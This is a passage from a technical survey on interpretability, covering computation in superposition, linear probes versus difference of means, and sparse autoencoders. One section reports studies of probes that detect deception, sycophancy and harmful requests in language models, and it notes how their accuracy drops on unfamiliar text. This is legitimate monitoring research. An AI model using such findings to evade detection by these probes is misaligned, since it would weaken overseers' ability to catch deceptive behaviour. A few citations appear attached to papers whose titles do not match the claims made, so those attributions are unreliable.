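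This has to stay well below 1, because the neuron must distinguish one active input from two. So d must be larger than m^(2/3). With a million features and 10,000 neurons, each neuron adds up 10,000 errors of 0.01, for a typical total of 1, which is at the limit. With 1,000 neurons, the total would be about 5.6, much larger than the signal.

The appendix repeats the √m figure as a corollary of a theorem about a chosen list of pairs, applied to all the pairs in a smaller set of features. This doesn't work either, because the width in that theorem grows with the number of pairs. That number is roughly the square of the number of features, so the width can't be as small as the square root of the number of features.

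Yet the random-weights construction does achieve a width of √m. Absent features cause no trouble there, because the activation vector is a sum of the active features' vectors only, and a random matrix gives each of them a random weight at each neuron. The sparse construction requires most weights to be exactly 0, so the small nonzero weights it gets instead cause errors. The random-weights construction doesn't require any weight to have a particular value. For inputs with exactly k active features, Hänni and colleagues prove that with random weights m can be any fixed power of d, with an error of about 1/√d. So √m is a correct upper bound, although the sparse construction's proof of it is wrong, and smaller widths are possible.

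Deep networks have to stop errors from growing between layers. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers that write each feature to a random set of neurons and round each neuron's input to the nearest whole number, which removes any error below 1/3. Each neuron again collects errors from about m/√d features, so the same condition on d applies. A network about m^(2/3) wide that alternates computation and error-correction layers can run a logical circuit with m gates per layer and a depth of up to any fixed power of m.

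### The price of choosing

The universal AND task is the same for every network. A trained network's task is harder because it needs particular ANDs, in a form that matches the next layer's weights. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network needs weights just to specify which ANDs it computes.

Suppose one network design must be able to compute any ordered list of m′ ANDs, given the right weights. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must hold at least as many bits as it takes to specify a list. For example, 10,000 features have about 50 million pairs, and specifying an ordered list of a million of them takes about 25.6 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that is 3.2 million weights, or a square matrix for about 1,800 neurons. In general, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits, so with square weight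 matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight, a layer needs on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. The argument holds for any activation function, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some mistakes.

Some of these bits specify the order of the list. If order didn't matter, the million pairs would take only about 7 million bits. Adler and Shavit's bound is also weaker for unordered outputs.

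The universal AND computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m, which appears to break this limit. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this about the original version of the construction, and explain that it places only the neurons in superposition, while each input and output has its own coordinate. The hidden layer is the same whichever pairs we care about, so the information about which pairs we chose is in the readoff vectors we pick. A matrix containing all the readoff vectors for 1,000 features has 499,500 rows, so it is far from square and has ample room for this information. When a neuron in the next layer uses one of those readoff vectors, its own weights encode the choice.

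Adler and Shavit also show that about √m′ log m′ neurons are enough, which is close to their lower bound and better than m^(2/3). Their construction assumes a constant number of active features, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with that number. For features that take part in only a few ANDs, it gives each output a random set of neurons and sends both inputs there, whereas the universal AND gives each input a random set and computes the AND where two sets overlap. Features that take part in many ANDs would cause too much interference this way, so the construction gives each of them its own set of neurons, as the universal AND does.

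### More than one layer

The same accounting applies to computations larger than a single AND. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, pack many small networks, or circuits, into one large network of the same depth. If each circuit is w neurons wide, the large network is d neurons wide, and at most k circuits are active on any input, the number that fits is about

d² / (k²w²),

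up to logarithms. With d = 10,000, w = 10 and k = 3, this is about 110,000 circuits, whereas separate neurons for each would allow 1,000. Multiplying by w² gives the total number of weights in the circuits, about d²/k², so the circuits never contain more weights than the large network does.

This work corrects an earlier version of the framework that underestimated how errors build up over several layers. An active circuit leaks into inactive circuits that share its neurons, and in the next layer some of that leakage comes back to the active circuits as noise. An inactive circuit has no activations, but its weights still pass the noise on. By a simple estimate, each layer multiplies the error by √(Tw/d), where T is the number of circuits. In superposition Tw is larger than d, so the error would grow until it overwhelmed the signal.

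The new construction prevents this in two ways. It copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, arranged so that two neurons from different circuits share at most one. It also requires inactive circuits to be unaffected by small disturbances, so that the ReLU holds a neuron at zero when only inactive circuits use it. Noise can then travel only through neurons that an active circuit uses. The readoff for a circuit neuron is the average over its copies, so the readoff vector is again a rescaled feature vector.

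*Circuits in Superposition 2* points out that the largest errors first appear in the second layer. Experiments with a single layer of computation therefore can't show whether a network has learned to control them.

### What training finds

These constructions show what weights could do. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the universal AND to see what they would learn. The main experiments used 100 features, with three active at a time, and 1,000 neurons to compute the 4,950 pairwise ANDs. Each feature had its own input coordinate, and a final linear layer read off the answers.

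Training found a solution in which every neuron used every input, rather than the sparse one. The weights took only one positive and one negative value, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes, depending on their weights for those features. The table shows the output of each class with a constant of 0.05, leaving out interference from other features.

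| Active features | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| first only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last columns, subtracting the middle two, and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The readoff has the same pattern of signs as the one for random weights, plus where the two features' weights agree and minus where they differ. Other combinations of the four columns give every other function of the two features, including XOR.

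Newgas estimates that the variance of the error scales as k²/d for this dense circuit. The same method gives roughly k/√d for the sparse construction, which falls more slowly as the layer gets wider. The dense circuit therefore has the smaller error variance when few features are active and the layer is wide. But the experiment hardly compared the two, because at this size the formula for the sparse construction gives p = 0.67, which isn't sparse.

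With ten or more active features, training began to favour solutions that don't compute the AND. One of them outputs about 0.4(f_i + f_j), which is the weak reading that needed no computation.

Another trained network probably does not compute in superposition, though its low loss suggested that it did. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented a toy model of *compressed computation*, in which 50 neurons appear to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its loss was lower than a network could get by computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) traces this advantage to the residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons and mixes them slightly on the way. This has the same effect as adding a mixing matrix to the correct answers, and the neurons lower the loss by dealing with the mixing.

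The evidence for this is fairly direct. The advantage grew with the size of the mixing matrix and vanished without it, and the directions the neurons learned lay mostly in the subspace of the matrix's 50 largest eigenvalues. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* also reports that a solution built from the mixing matrix alone reproduced the general shape of the loss but didn't match the trained model.

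Removing the mixing isn't enough to make the network share its neurons. Under the usual squared error, it still computes half of the functions well and leaves out the others. Later experiments used the fourth power of the error, which gives a much larger penalty for leaving out a function, and training then spread the 50 neurons over all 100 functions.

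## What a probe finds and what it does not

In the examples so far, we worked out readoff vectors from known feature vectors. Researchers who study a trained network don't know its feature vectors, so they fit a probe to labeled activation vectors, such as those from a thousand texts marked as French or not French. The probe estimates a readoff vector, which can point in a very different direction from the feature vector however much data there is.

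### The least-squares probe

A least-squares probe minimises the average squared difference between the reading r · a(x) + b and the label, where b is a constant. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every entry of the activation vector, because otherwise a small change to r would reduce it. Let Σ be the d × d matrix of covariances between the entries of the activation vector, and let Cov(a, f_i) be the list of their covariances with the feature. The covariances of the entries with the reading are Σr, so Σr must equal Cov(a, f_i), and

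r = Σ⁻¹ Cov(a, f_i).

In the two-dimensional example, φ_1 is (1, 0) and φ_2 is (0.8, 0.6). If each feature is present in half of the texts, independently of the other, then Cov(a, f_1) is φ_1/4, which points along the feature vector. Multiplying it by Σ⁻¹ gives the exact readoff vector, (1, −4/3), which is 53 degrees from the feature vector.

We can see what causes the turn by adding random noise to the activations, with variance σ² in every direction. If feature 2 has variance v, the probe for feature 1 points along

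φ_1 − 0.8 · v/(v + σ²) · φ_2,

where 0.8 is the dot product of φ_1 and φ_2. When v is zero, there is no interference to cancel and the probe points along φ_1. It is 19 degrees away when v equals the noise variance, 38 degrees away when v is four times as large, and 50 degrees away when v is 25 times as large. Turning further from φ_2 removes more interference, but the probe then has to be longer to keep its reading of feature 1, and a longer probe magnifies the noise.

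Most researchers also penalise long probes. Adding λ times the squared length of r to the error replaces Σ with Σ + λI, where I is the identity matrix, which has the same effect as increasing the noise variance by λ. A heavy penalty moves the probe's direction back towards that of Cov(a, f_i). The choice of penalty matters most when there are fewer labelled texts than dimensions, which is common. Σ then has no inverse. Some probe will usually fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random, so only accuracy on other texts counts as evidence.

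In superposition, a least-squares probe can have the right direction but the wrong length for estimating a feature's value. If the feature vectors are random and the features independent, interference is about equally strong in every direction, so the probe points roughly along φ_i. If a network represents a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, each feature is present in one text in 50,000. A probe fitted to texts at this natural frequency gives a reading of about 0.004 when the feature is present, because nearly all of the squared error comes from texts without it. If half of the training texts contain the feature, the reading is about 0.98. Both probes can detect the feature equally well with a suitable threshold, but only the second gives a reading close to the feature's value.

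### From the probe back to a feature vector

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained linear decoders on brain recordings to learn which brain areas carried the signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simple example of how the decoder's weights can mislead. In it, one measurement equals a behaviour score minus some noise, and another measurement is the noise alone. Adding the two predicts the score perfectly, so the decoder gives them equal weight, although the second has nothing to do with behaviour. In our terms, the feature vector is (1, 0) and the readoff vector is (1, 1).

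In 2014, Haufe and colleagues proposed a correction that multiplies the decoder's weights by the covariance of the data and divides the result by the variance of the decoder's output, as *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* describes. In the example, this turns (1, 1) back into (1, 0).

For a network, suppose that the activation vector is a sum, a(x) = Φf(x), and that the probe reads feature i exactly. Then

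Σr_i = Cov(a, r_i · a) = Cov(a, f_i) = the sum of Cov(f_i, f_j) φ_j over all features j.

Dividing by the variance of f_i leaves φ_i plus multiples of the vectors of the other features correlated with feature i. The correction therefore recovers φ_i if feature i is uncorrelated with all the others, but generally not otherwise.

It is often easier to skip the probe and subtract the average activation vector of texts without the feature from that of texts with it. This *difference of means* turns out to be the same vector. If a share p of the texts has the feature, and the two averages are μ⁺ and μ⁻, then

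Cov(a, f_i) = p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

and p(1 − p) is the variance of a 0/1 feature. For a least-squares probe, the correction gives a vector in exactly the same direction as the difference of means even if the probe is inaccurate, because multiplying by Σ undoes the multiplication by Σ⁻¹. Only the length can differ, since the readings of an inaccurate probe vary less than the feature does.

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves this identity and shows how the two kinds of vector respond to a change of scale. If we multiply one coordinate of every activation vector by 1,000, that entry of the difference of means grows by a factor of 1,000. The matching weight of an unpenalised logistic regression, a standard classifier that fits the probability of the label, shrinks by the same factor. When we change the basis, feature vectors change in the same way as the difference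 of means, and readoff vectors change in the same way as the regression weights.

### Two features that occur together

Correlated features are the main weakness of both methods. Suppose that features 1 and 2 are each present in half of the texts and have a correlation of 0.5. Then 3/8 of the texts have both, 3/8 have neither, and 1/8 have each one alone. Feature 2 is present in 75% of the texts with feature 1 and in 25% of those without it, so the difference of means for feature 1 is

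φ_1 + 0.5φ_2.

In the two-dimensional example, the correlation shifts the estimate of the feature vector to (1.4, 0.3), about 12 degrees away from φ_1. The least-squares probe is still (1, −4/3), because that vector gives the right value for all four combinations of the features, however often each occurs.

Correlation between features can also make unrelated directions look related. If the true feature vectors are orthogonal, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two differences of means are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Their cosine is 0.8, so they are 37 degrees apart. Two uncorrelated features whose vectors are 37 degrees apart would give the same angle. You therefore can't tell from this angle alone whether the network stores the features in similar directions or the features tend to occur together in the texts.

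Labels for both features solve the problem in this case. Subtracting half of feature 2's difference of means from feature 1's leaves ¾φ_1. One can also remove the correlation by collecting equal numbers of texts with each of the four combinations, or use minimal pairs, where only one feature changes. But balancing a dataset removes only the correlations that its makers know about, and a language model may represent many features that nobody has labelled.

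When researchers can control all the relevant features, they can also derive probes from feature vectors. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) fits a linear model that predicts activations from which item fills each position, using digit sequences and short sentences with a subject, verb and object. Inverting this model gives a probe for each position without separate training. These probes largely match the accuracy of trained ones and do badly at the same positions.

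### Comparisons in trained networks

We seldom know the true feature vector in a real network, so we can't easily tell which estimate is better. Pahde and colleagues got around this by putting the features into the images. They added timestamps to some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and used computer-generated birds whose parts they could swap. They then ran the network on each image with and without the feature to get a reference direction for that image.

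They compared this reference direction with the difference of means and with the weights of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap. The difference of means was closer to the reference than the classifier's weights were in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16, on all three datasets. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the feature from images without it.

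Confusing a feature vector with a readoff vector can lead to false conclusions about a network. In another example from Pahde and colleagues, a model's output depends only on the first coordinate minus the second, and the concept's direction is (1, 1), so the concept has no effect on the output. Testing the model's sensitivity along the difference of means correctly gives zero, but testing it along the classifier's weights gives a positive or negative result, depending on the direction of unrelated noise in the data.

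The practical benefit of using the difference of means varied. Pahde and colleagues retrained networks to be less sensitive along an estimated direction and measured how much of the evidence for each prediction came from the timestamp. In VGG16, that share fell from 62% to 26% with the difference of means, but only to 54% with the best of four linear classifiers. In two other networks, the methods were within about three percentage points of one another. On the X-rays, one of those two networks reached 74% accuracy on brightened images with logistic regression and 67% with the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may have done worse because other signals were correlated with brightness, which is the weakness described above.

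In language models, the two kinds of vector can point in very different directions. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activation vectors from models that were reasoning step by step and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled each vector by whether the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict the label on 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Across 150 probes, the median cosine between the probe after Haufe's correction and the difference of means was 0.99. The cosine between the uncorrected and corrected probes was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, which correspond to angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

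The 0.99 is weak evidence that either vector is the true feature vector, because the two vectors algebraically have the same direction for any least-squares probe. It mainly shows that these penalised logistic probes behave much like least-squares ones. The low cosines are more informative because they rule out treating the probe as an approximate difference of means. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a related case, in which a linear classifier separates two classes fairly well even though their activations overlap heavily along the difference of means.

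### Accuracy on new kinds of text

A probe that cancels interference should outperform one that doesn't on data like its training data, but the interference may differ in other data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means for detecting deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, the training texts were true facts that the model received as either an "honest" or a "deceptive" assistant, and the probes used only activations from the fact itself.

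The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5. "Familiar" texts come from the same source as the training data, and "new" texts come from other datasets or, for sycophancy, from a different subject.

| Behaviour and tokens read | Logistic, familiar | Mean difference, familiar | Logistic, new | Mean difference, new |
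|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, all tokens | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.679 |
| Deception, last token | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.571 | 0.696 |
| High stakes, all tokens | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.774 | 0.737 |
| High stakes, last token | 0.968 | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.687 |
| Sycophancy, all tokens | 0.970 | 0.928 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Sycophancy, last token | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.847 | 0.879 |

On familiar texts, logistic regression does better than the difference of means, or about equally well, in every row. On new texts, it does better when the detector averages over all the relevant tokens, but equally well or worse when the detector reads only the last one. The largest gap on new texts is for deception, where the difference of means scores 0.125 higher. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by how well the difference of means performed at each, which gives it a slight advantage, so the table doesn't support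 a general rule about which method transfers better.

The two-dimensional example suggests one way a good probe can do badly on new data. Suppose new texts contain a third feature with vector (0, 1), which never varied in training. This feature doesn't change a reading along φ_1, but r_1 gives −4/3 when only the new feature is present. The adjustment that removes φ_2 from the probe's reading also makes the reading depend on the new feature.

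A feature vector can also move a long way without harming a probe's performance. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two models trained further from the same base. One was a chat model, and the other was trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on held-out prompts like the training ones, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from other sources. A probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so the rest of a rotation does not affect its readings.

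### When two probes are the same

The angle between two probes can be just as misleading. In the earlier construction with a shared component, c_i and c_i + 3b* give identical readings on every input, but the cosine between them is only 0.32.

A better comparison weights the cosine by the covariance of the activations. For two probes u and v, this *Mahalanobis cosine* is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

The numerator is the covariance of the two readings and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the expression is the correlation between the readings. It is 1 for the pair above. Unlike the ordinary cosine, it doesn't depend on the choice of basis.

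Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested whether this measure explains how well probes transfer between datasets. They trained a logistic probe on each of ten datasets about truthfulness, using activations from Llama-3.3-70B, and measured its AUROC on the others. They then compared each probe with one trained on the target dataset. The Mahalanobis cosine between the two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC, and the ordinary cosine for 44%. Across other layers, models and subjects, the first figure never fell below 93%, while the second fell as low as 6%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which first reported the relationship, attributes the ordinary cosine's weaker results to the thousands of directions in which activations barely vary. The data had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192,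 and a probe's components in the remaining dimensions are mostly noise.

Ying and colleagues also show mathematically why the relationship is almost linear. Let s be the gap between a probe's average readings for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the readings in each class follow a normal distribution, s alone determines the AUROC. When the best possible probe separates the classes very well, s also nearly determines the Mahalanobis cosine with that probe, which is about s/√(4 + s²). For s = 0, 1 and 2, the cosines are 0, 0.45 and 0.71, and the AUROCs are 0.50, 0.76 and 0.92. From each value of s to the next, the AUROC rises about 0.6 times as much as the cosine.

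This comparison is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it, because it requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new dataset, and anyone with those labels could measure the AUROC directly. The relationship was also weaker, at 79%, when the difference of means replaced the probe trained on the new dataset. The derivation requires the best readoff vector for the new dataset, which the difference of means generally isn't.

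### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the feature's value can be read from the activation vector, to the measured accuracy, on inputs like those in the test. It doesn't show that the vector contains a separate component for the feature.

Take the two features with a correlation of 0.5 again, but suppose that the layer stores only feature 2, so φ_1 is zero. The least-squares probe for feature 1 then gives a reading of 0.25 when feature 2 is absent and 0.75 when it is present. With a threshold at 1/2, it classifies feature 1 correctly in 75% of texts, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing it on more held-out texts from the same source would give about the same accuracy. The difference of means for feature 1 is 0.5φ_2, so even the methods for estimating feature vectors return a plausible-looking vector for a feature that the layer doesn't store.

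Tsatsos found signs of this kind of substitution in the probes for harmful requests, which were partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful. On prompts from other sources, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. A classifier given only the words of the prompt came within 0.03 AUROC of the probe for one model, although the gap was as large as 0.20 for others.

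A probe is most likely to detect the wrong thing when the training data contains an easy substitute for the feature. A sycophantic reply agrees with the user, so a probe could score well by detecting agreement. Bajwa and Poesio tried to prevent this by including genuine agreement, in which the user was right, as 29% of their non-sycophantic examples. But they didn't measure how well the probes separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement, and they acknowledge that the scores in the table may partly reflect agreement alone.

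Even a perfect probe on perfectly balanced data doesn't show whether a feature has a separate component. In the earlier three-dimensional example, OR had an exact readoff vector although its own feature vector could be zero. The XOR probes in the previous section raise the same possibility for language models. Minimal pairs can settle some of these cases. If the layer stores only feature 2, changing feature 1 while holding feature 2 fixed doesn't change the activation vector. No such pair exists for OR, because OR can't change unless one of the two original features does.

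A probe's failure is also only limited evidence that a feature is absent. A ReLU can sometimes recover a feature that no linear probe reads accurately, as with the two features stored in one dimension. A failed probe may also have had too few examples or too heavy a penalty. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that probes tested on new questions from the same task had an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. On other tasks that needed the same type of reasoning, the averages fell to 0.71 and 0.67. The lower scores measure how well those particular vectors transfer, and a probe trained on the new task usually did much better.

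## Sparse autoencoders as a test of both senses

Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a fixed list, its *dictionary*. If the dictionary has n entries, the SAE's encoder computes n values,

z_i = ReLU(r_i · a(x) + b_i),

and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation vector:

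â(x) = z_1φ_1 + z_2φ_2 + … + z_nφ_n + c.

Each unit i is called a *latent* and has its own r_i and φ_i, and z_i is its value. Training adjusts the vectors and the constants b_i and c to minimise the squared distance between a(x) and â(x) plus a penalty on the sum of the values. The penalty keeps most values at 0. Instead of using a penalty, a *TopK* SAE keeps only the k largest values on each input.

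The rows of the encoder's weight matrix are readoff vectors, and the columns of the decoder's are feature vectors. An SAE can therefore succeed only if the activation vectors are close to sparse sums of feature vectors and a single dot product can recover each feature's value.

A sparse autoencoder's success is stronger evidence that activations are sums of feature vectors than that features have good readoff vectors. A latent's value is by definition whatever its encoder row reads, so every latent is readable. We still need labelled examples to find out whether a particular property of the text, such as being in French, has a good readoff vector.

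### Encoder rows and decoder columns

An SAE with *tied* weights uses each decoder column as the corresponding encoder row, so r_i = φ_i. An SAE with *untied* weights can learn different vectors for the two. In the two-dimensional example, where the feature vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a tied SAE reads 0.8 for feature 1 when only feature 2 is present. Adding a constant of −0.8 removes this false reading but also reduces the reading when only feature 1 is present from 1 to 0.2. An untied SAE can learn the exact readoff vector (1, −4/3) and needs no constant.

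Garg and colleagues note that the difference between encoder and decoder weights has caused confusion about which are the "true" feature vectors. They answer that a feature has both kinds. The decoder column φ_i describes what an active latent adds to the activation vector, and the encoder row r_i describes how to measure the latent. The lengths of these vectors are partly arbitrary, because doubling r_i and the bias b_i while halving φ_i leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The usual training method therefore fixes the length of every decoder column at 1.

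The sparsity penalty can also make the two vectors differ when the network's own features are orthogonal. Suppose that every word beginning with L adds (1, 0) to the activation vector, and that "lion" also adds (0, 1). The obvious dictionary is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which rebuilds "lion" with two latents of value 1, for a total of 2. But the dictionary (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds "lion" with the second latent alone, at a value of 1.41, so its penalty is lower.

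This only works if the first latent stays off for "lion", which it does if its encoder row is (1, −1). That row is 45 degrees from its decoder column, (1, 0). The second latent's encoder row, (0, 1.41), is also 45 degrees from its decoder column.

Researchers call this *feature absorption*. "Begins with L" still has an exact linear readoff from the activation vectors, and a probe would find it. But the SAE latent that matches "begins with L" on most words is 0 on "lion". So a property can have a good readoff vector even when the latent for it misses some examples.

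### Different seeds, different latents

If activation vectors had only one decomposition into sparse features, and training always found it, two SAEs with different random starting weights would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

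Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The encoder and decoder cosines rose and fell together, so comparing only one kind of vector would have given similar results.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each SAE sampled from one large pool of equally easy-to-find features, a latent with a 58% chance of being absent from one other SAE would be absent from all eight others only about 1% of the time. So there seems to be a core of features that most runs find, plus a large remainder that differs from run to run. Larger SAEs also overlapped less, whereas larger samples from a fixed pool should overlap more.

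Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. However, overlap increased with longer training, so the larger SAEs may have needed more data. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents in common. The unshared latents were also not all noise, since one of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

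These results cast doubt on whether the sum is unique. They don't affect the readoff, because a latent that appears with only one seed can still be read from the activation vector.

### What one step cannot recover

Finding the best sparse code for an activation vector, given a dictionary, means solving an optimisation problem, which takes many steps. An SAE's encoder instead computes a code in a single step that it learned in training. Statisticians call this shortcut *amortised inference*, and the resulting loss of accuracy is the *amortisation gap*. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and training has used that flexibility well.

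O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a ReLU encoder isn't flexible enough to recover every sparse code exactly in superposition, even when the dictionary allows exact recovery by other methods. In short, when feature i is active, its reading is r_i · a(x) + b_i, because the ReLU has no effect. If feature j becomes active too, the reading for feature i must stay the same, so r_i · φ_j must be zero. This holds for every pair, so RΦ is zero off the diagonal. Its diagonal entries can't be zero, so its rank is m, which is impossible when d is smaller than m. The ReLU and the constant can remove interference from the readings of absent features, but not from those of active ones.

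The smallest example is three vectors that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Suppose that feature values are never negative and that at most two features are active. An exact r_1 would have to be a nonzero vector orthogonal to both φ_2 and φ_3. No vector in the plane satisfies this, so no exact r_1 exists. If we instead read each feature along its own vector, then when features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, both readings are 0.5.

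*Matching pursuit* does better. It finds the dictionary vector with the largest dot product with the activation vector, subtracts that vector multiplied by the dot product, and repeats this on what is left, the *residual*. In this example features 1 and 2 tie, so we can start by subtracting 0.5φ_1. The residual then has a dot product of 0.75 with φ_2. After we subtract 0.75φ_2, the new residual has a dot product of 0.375 with φ_1, which raises the estimate for feature 1 to 0.875. The next step raises the estimate for feature 2 to 0.94, and both estimates approach 1 as the steps continue. The procedure isn't linear, even though each step uses only dot products, because the residual depends on which vectors were selected earlier.

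The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code. O'Neill and colleagues say it doesn't conflict with earlier proofs that one-step encoders recover most codes with high probability when the codes are random. The same contrast between worst-case and typical inputs applies to linear readoffs in general, so experiments are needed to measure the gap in practice.

In the simulations, 16 features shared 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time, and each method's score was the correlation between its recovered values and the true ones. When every method had the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-step encoder. An iterative search that started from the one-step encoder's output scored highest. The hidden-layer encoder's advantage was slightly bigger in a larger test with known codes, which had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

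The results on a real model were mixed. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 vectors on a layer of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions. One copy of GPT-4o described what each of 500 latents responded to, and another copy used the descriptions to predict where the latents would be active. The median F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.83 with the hidden-layer encoder and about 0.6 with both the ordinary SAE and an iterative method. They suspect they tuned the iterative method badly. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about iterative encoders in general.

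Some researchers prefer the one-step encoder because a stronger one might extract features that the model itself cannot use. O'Neill and colleagues reply that many rounds of attention and other processing produce the activations, so there is no reason to expect one step to be enough to decode them. Vompa adds that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can provably carry out iterative sparse decoding over several layers.

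Both sides are partly right, because they describe different uses of a feature. A neuron in the next layer computes one dot product, so the one-step encoder is a fair model of what that neuron can detect. Features that only an iterative method can recover would matter to computations spread over several layers. The proof that transformers can perform such computations doesn't show that trained language models do.

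### Encoders that take several steps

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces MP-SAE, which builds matching pursuit into an SAE so that the dictionary and the step-by-step encoder train together. On activations from four image models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than standard SAEs with the same number of active latents.

They also tested MP-SAE on artificial data with a hierarchy of 20 features. Three of the 11 parent features had three children each. Two standard SAEs absorbed parents into children, as in the "lion" example. A third type, designed for hierarchies, kept parents and children separate but gave siblings a negative overlap that the true vectors did not have. MP-SAE recovered both the parent-child and sibling relations as long as the siblings' vectors did not overlap too much.

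The dictionaries that MP-SAE learned from image models are far from the usual picture of almost orthogonal vectors. Over the whole dictionary, the vectors overlapped more than those of standard SAEs, but the ones active on the same input overlapped less. Only active features cause interference, so a network can tolerate large overlaps between features that are never active together. The earlier constructions with shared components show that linear readoffs can be reliable without almost orthogonal vectors. Costa and colleagues hold that reliable readoffs need such vectors, and therefore include them in their definition of the linear representation hypothesis.

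Vompa's alternative, IHT-SAE, starts from the code of a one-step TopK encoder. Each round uses the residual to correct all the estimates at once, then keeps the k largest. Unlike matching pursuit, IHT-SAE doesn't need more rounds when more features are active. Vompa compared the encoders on CLIP, which relates images to text, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. All used 32 active latents and dictionaries four times as large as the layer. The table also shows how much the model's own loss rose when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals.

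| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.056 | 99.89% | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.029 | 99.89% | 0.098 |
| IHT, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.023 | 99.89% | 0.125 |
| IHT, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.026 | 99.88% | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 76.2% | 0.020 | 99.90% | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every iterative encoder cut the added loss by about half or more. On Qwen, only matching pursuit reduced it, and 8 or 16 rounds of IHT increased it. Vompa attributes this to a few values in the language model that are far larger than the rest. Matching pursuit removes these first, so they no longer distort the readings of smaller features. The best encoder may therefore depend on the model.

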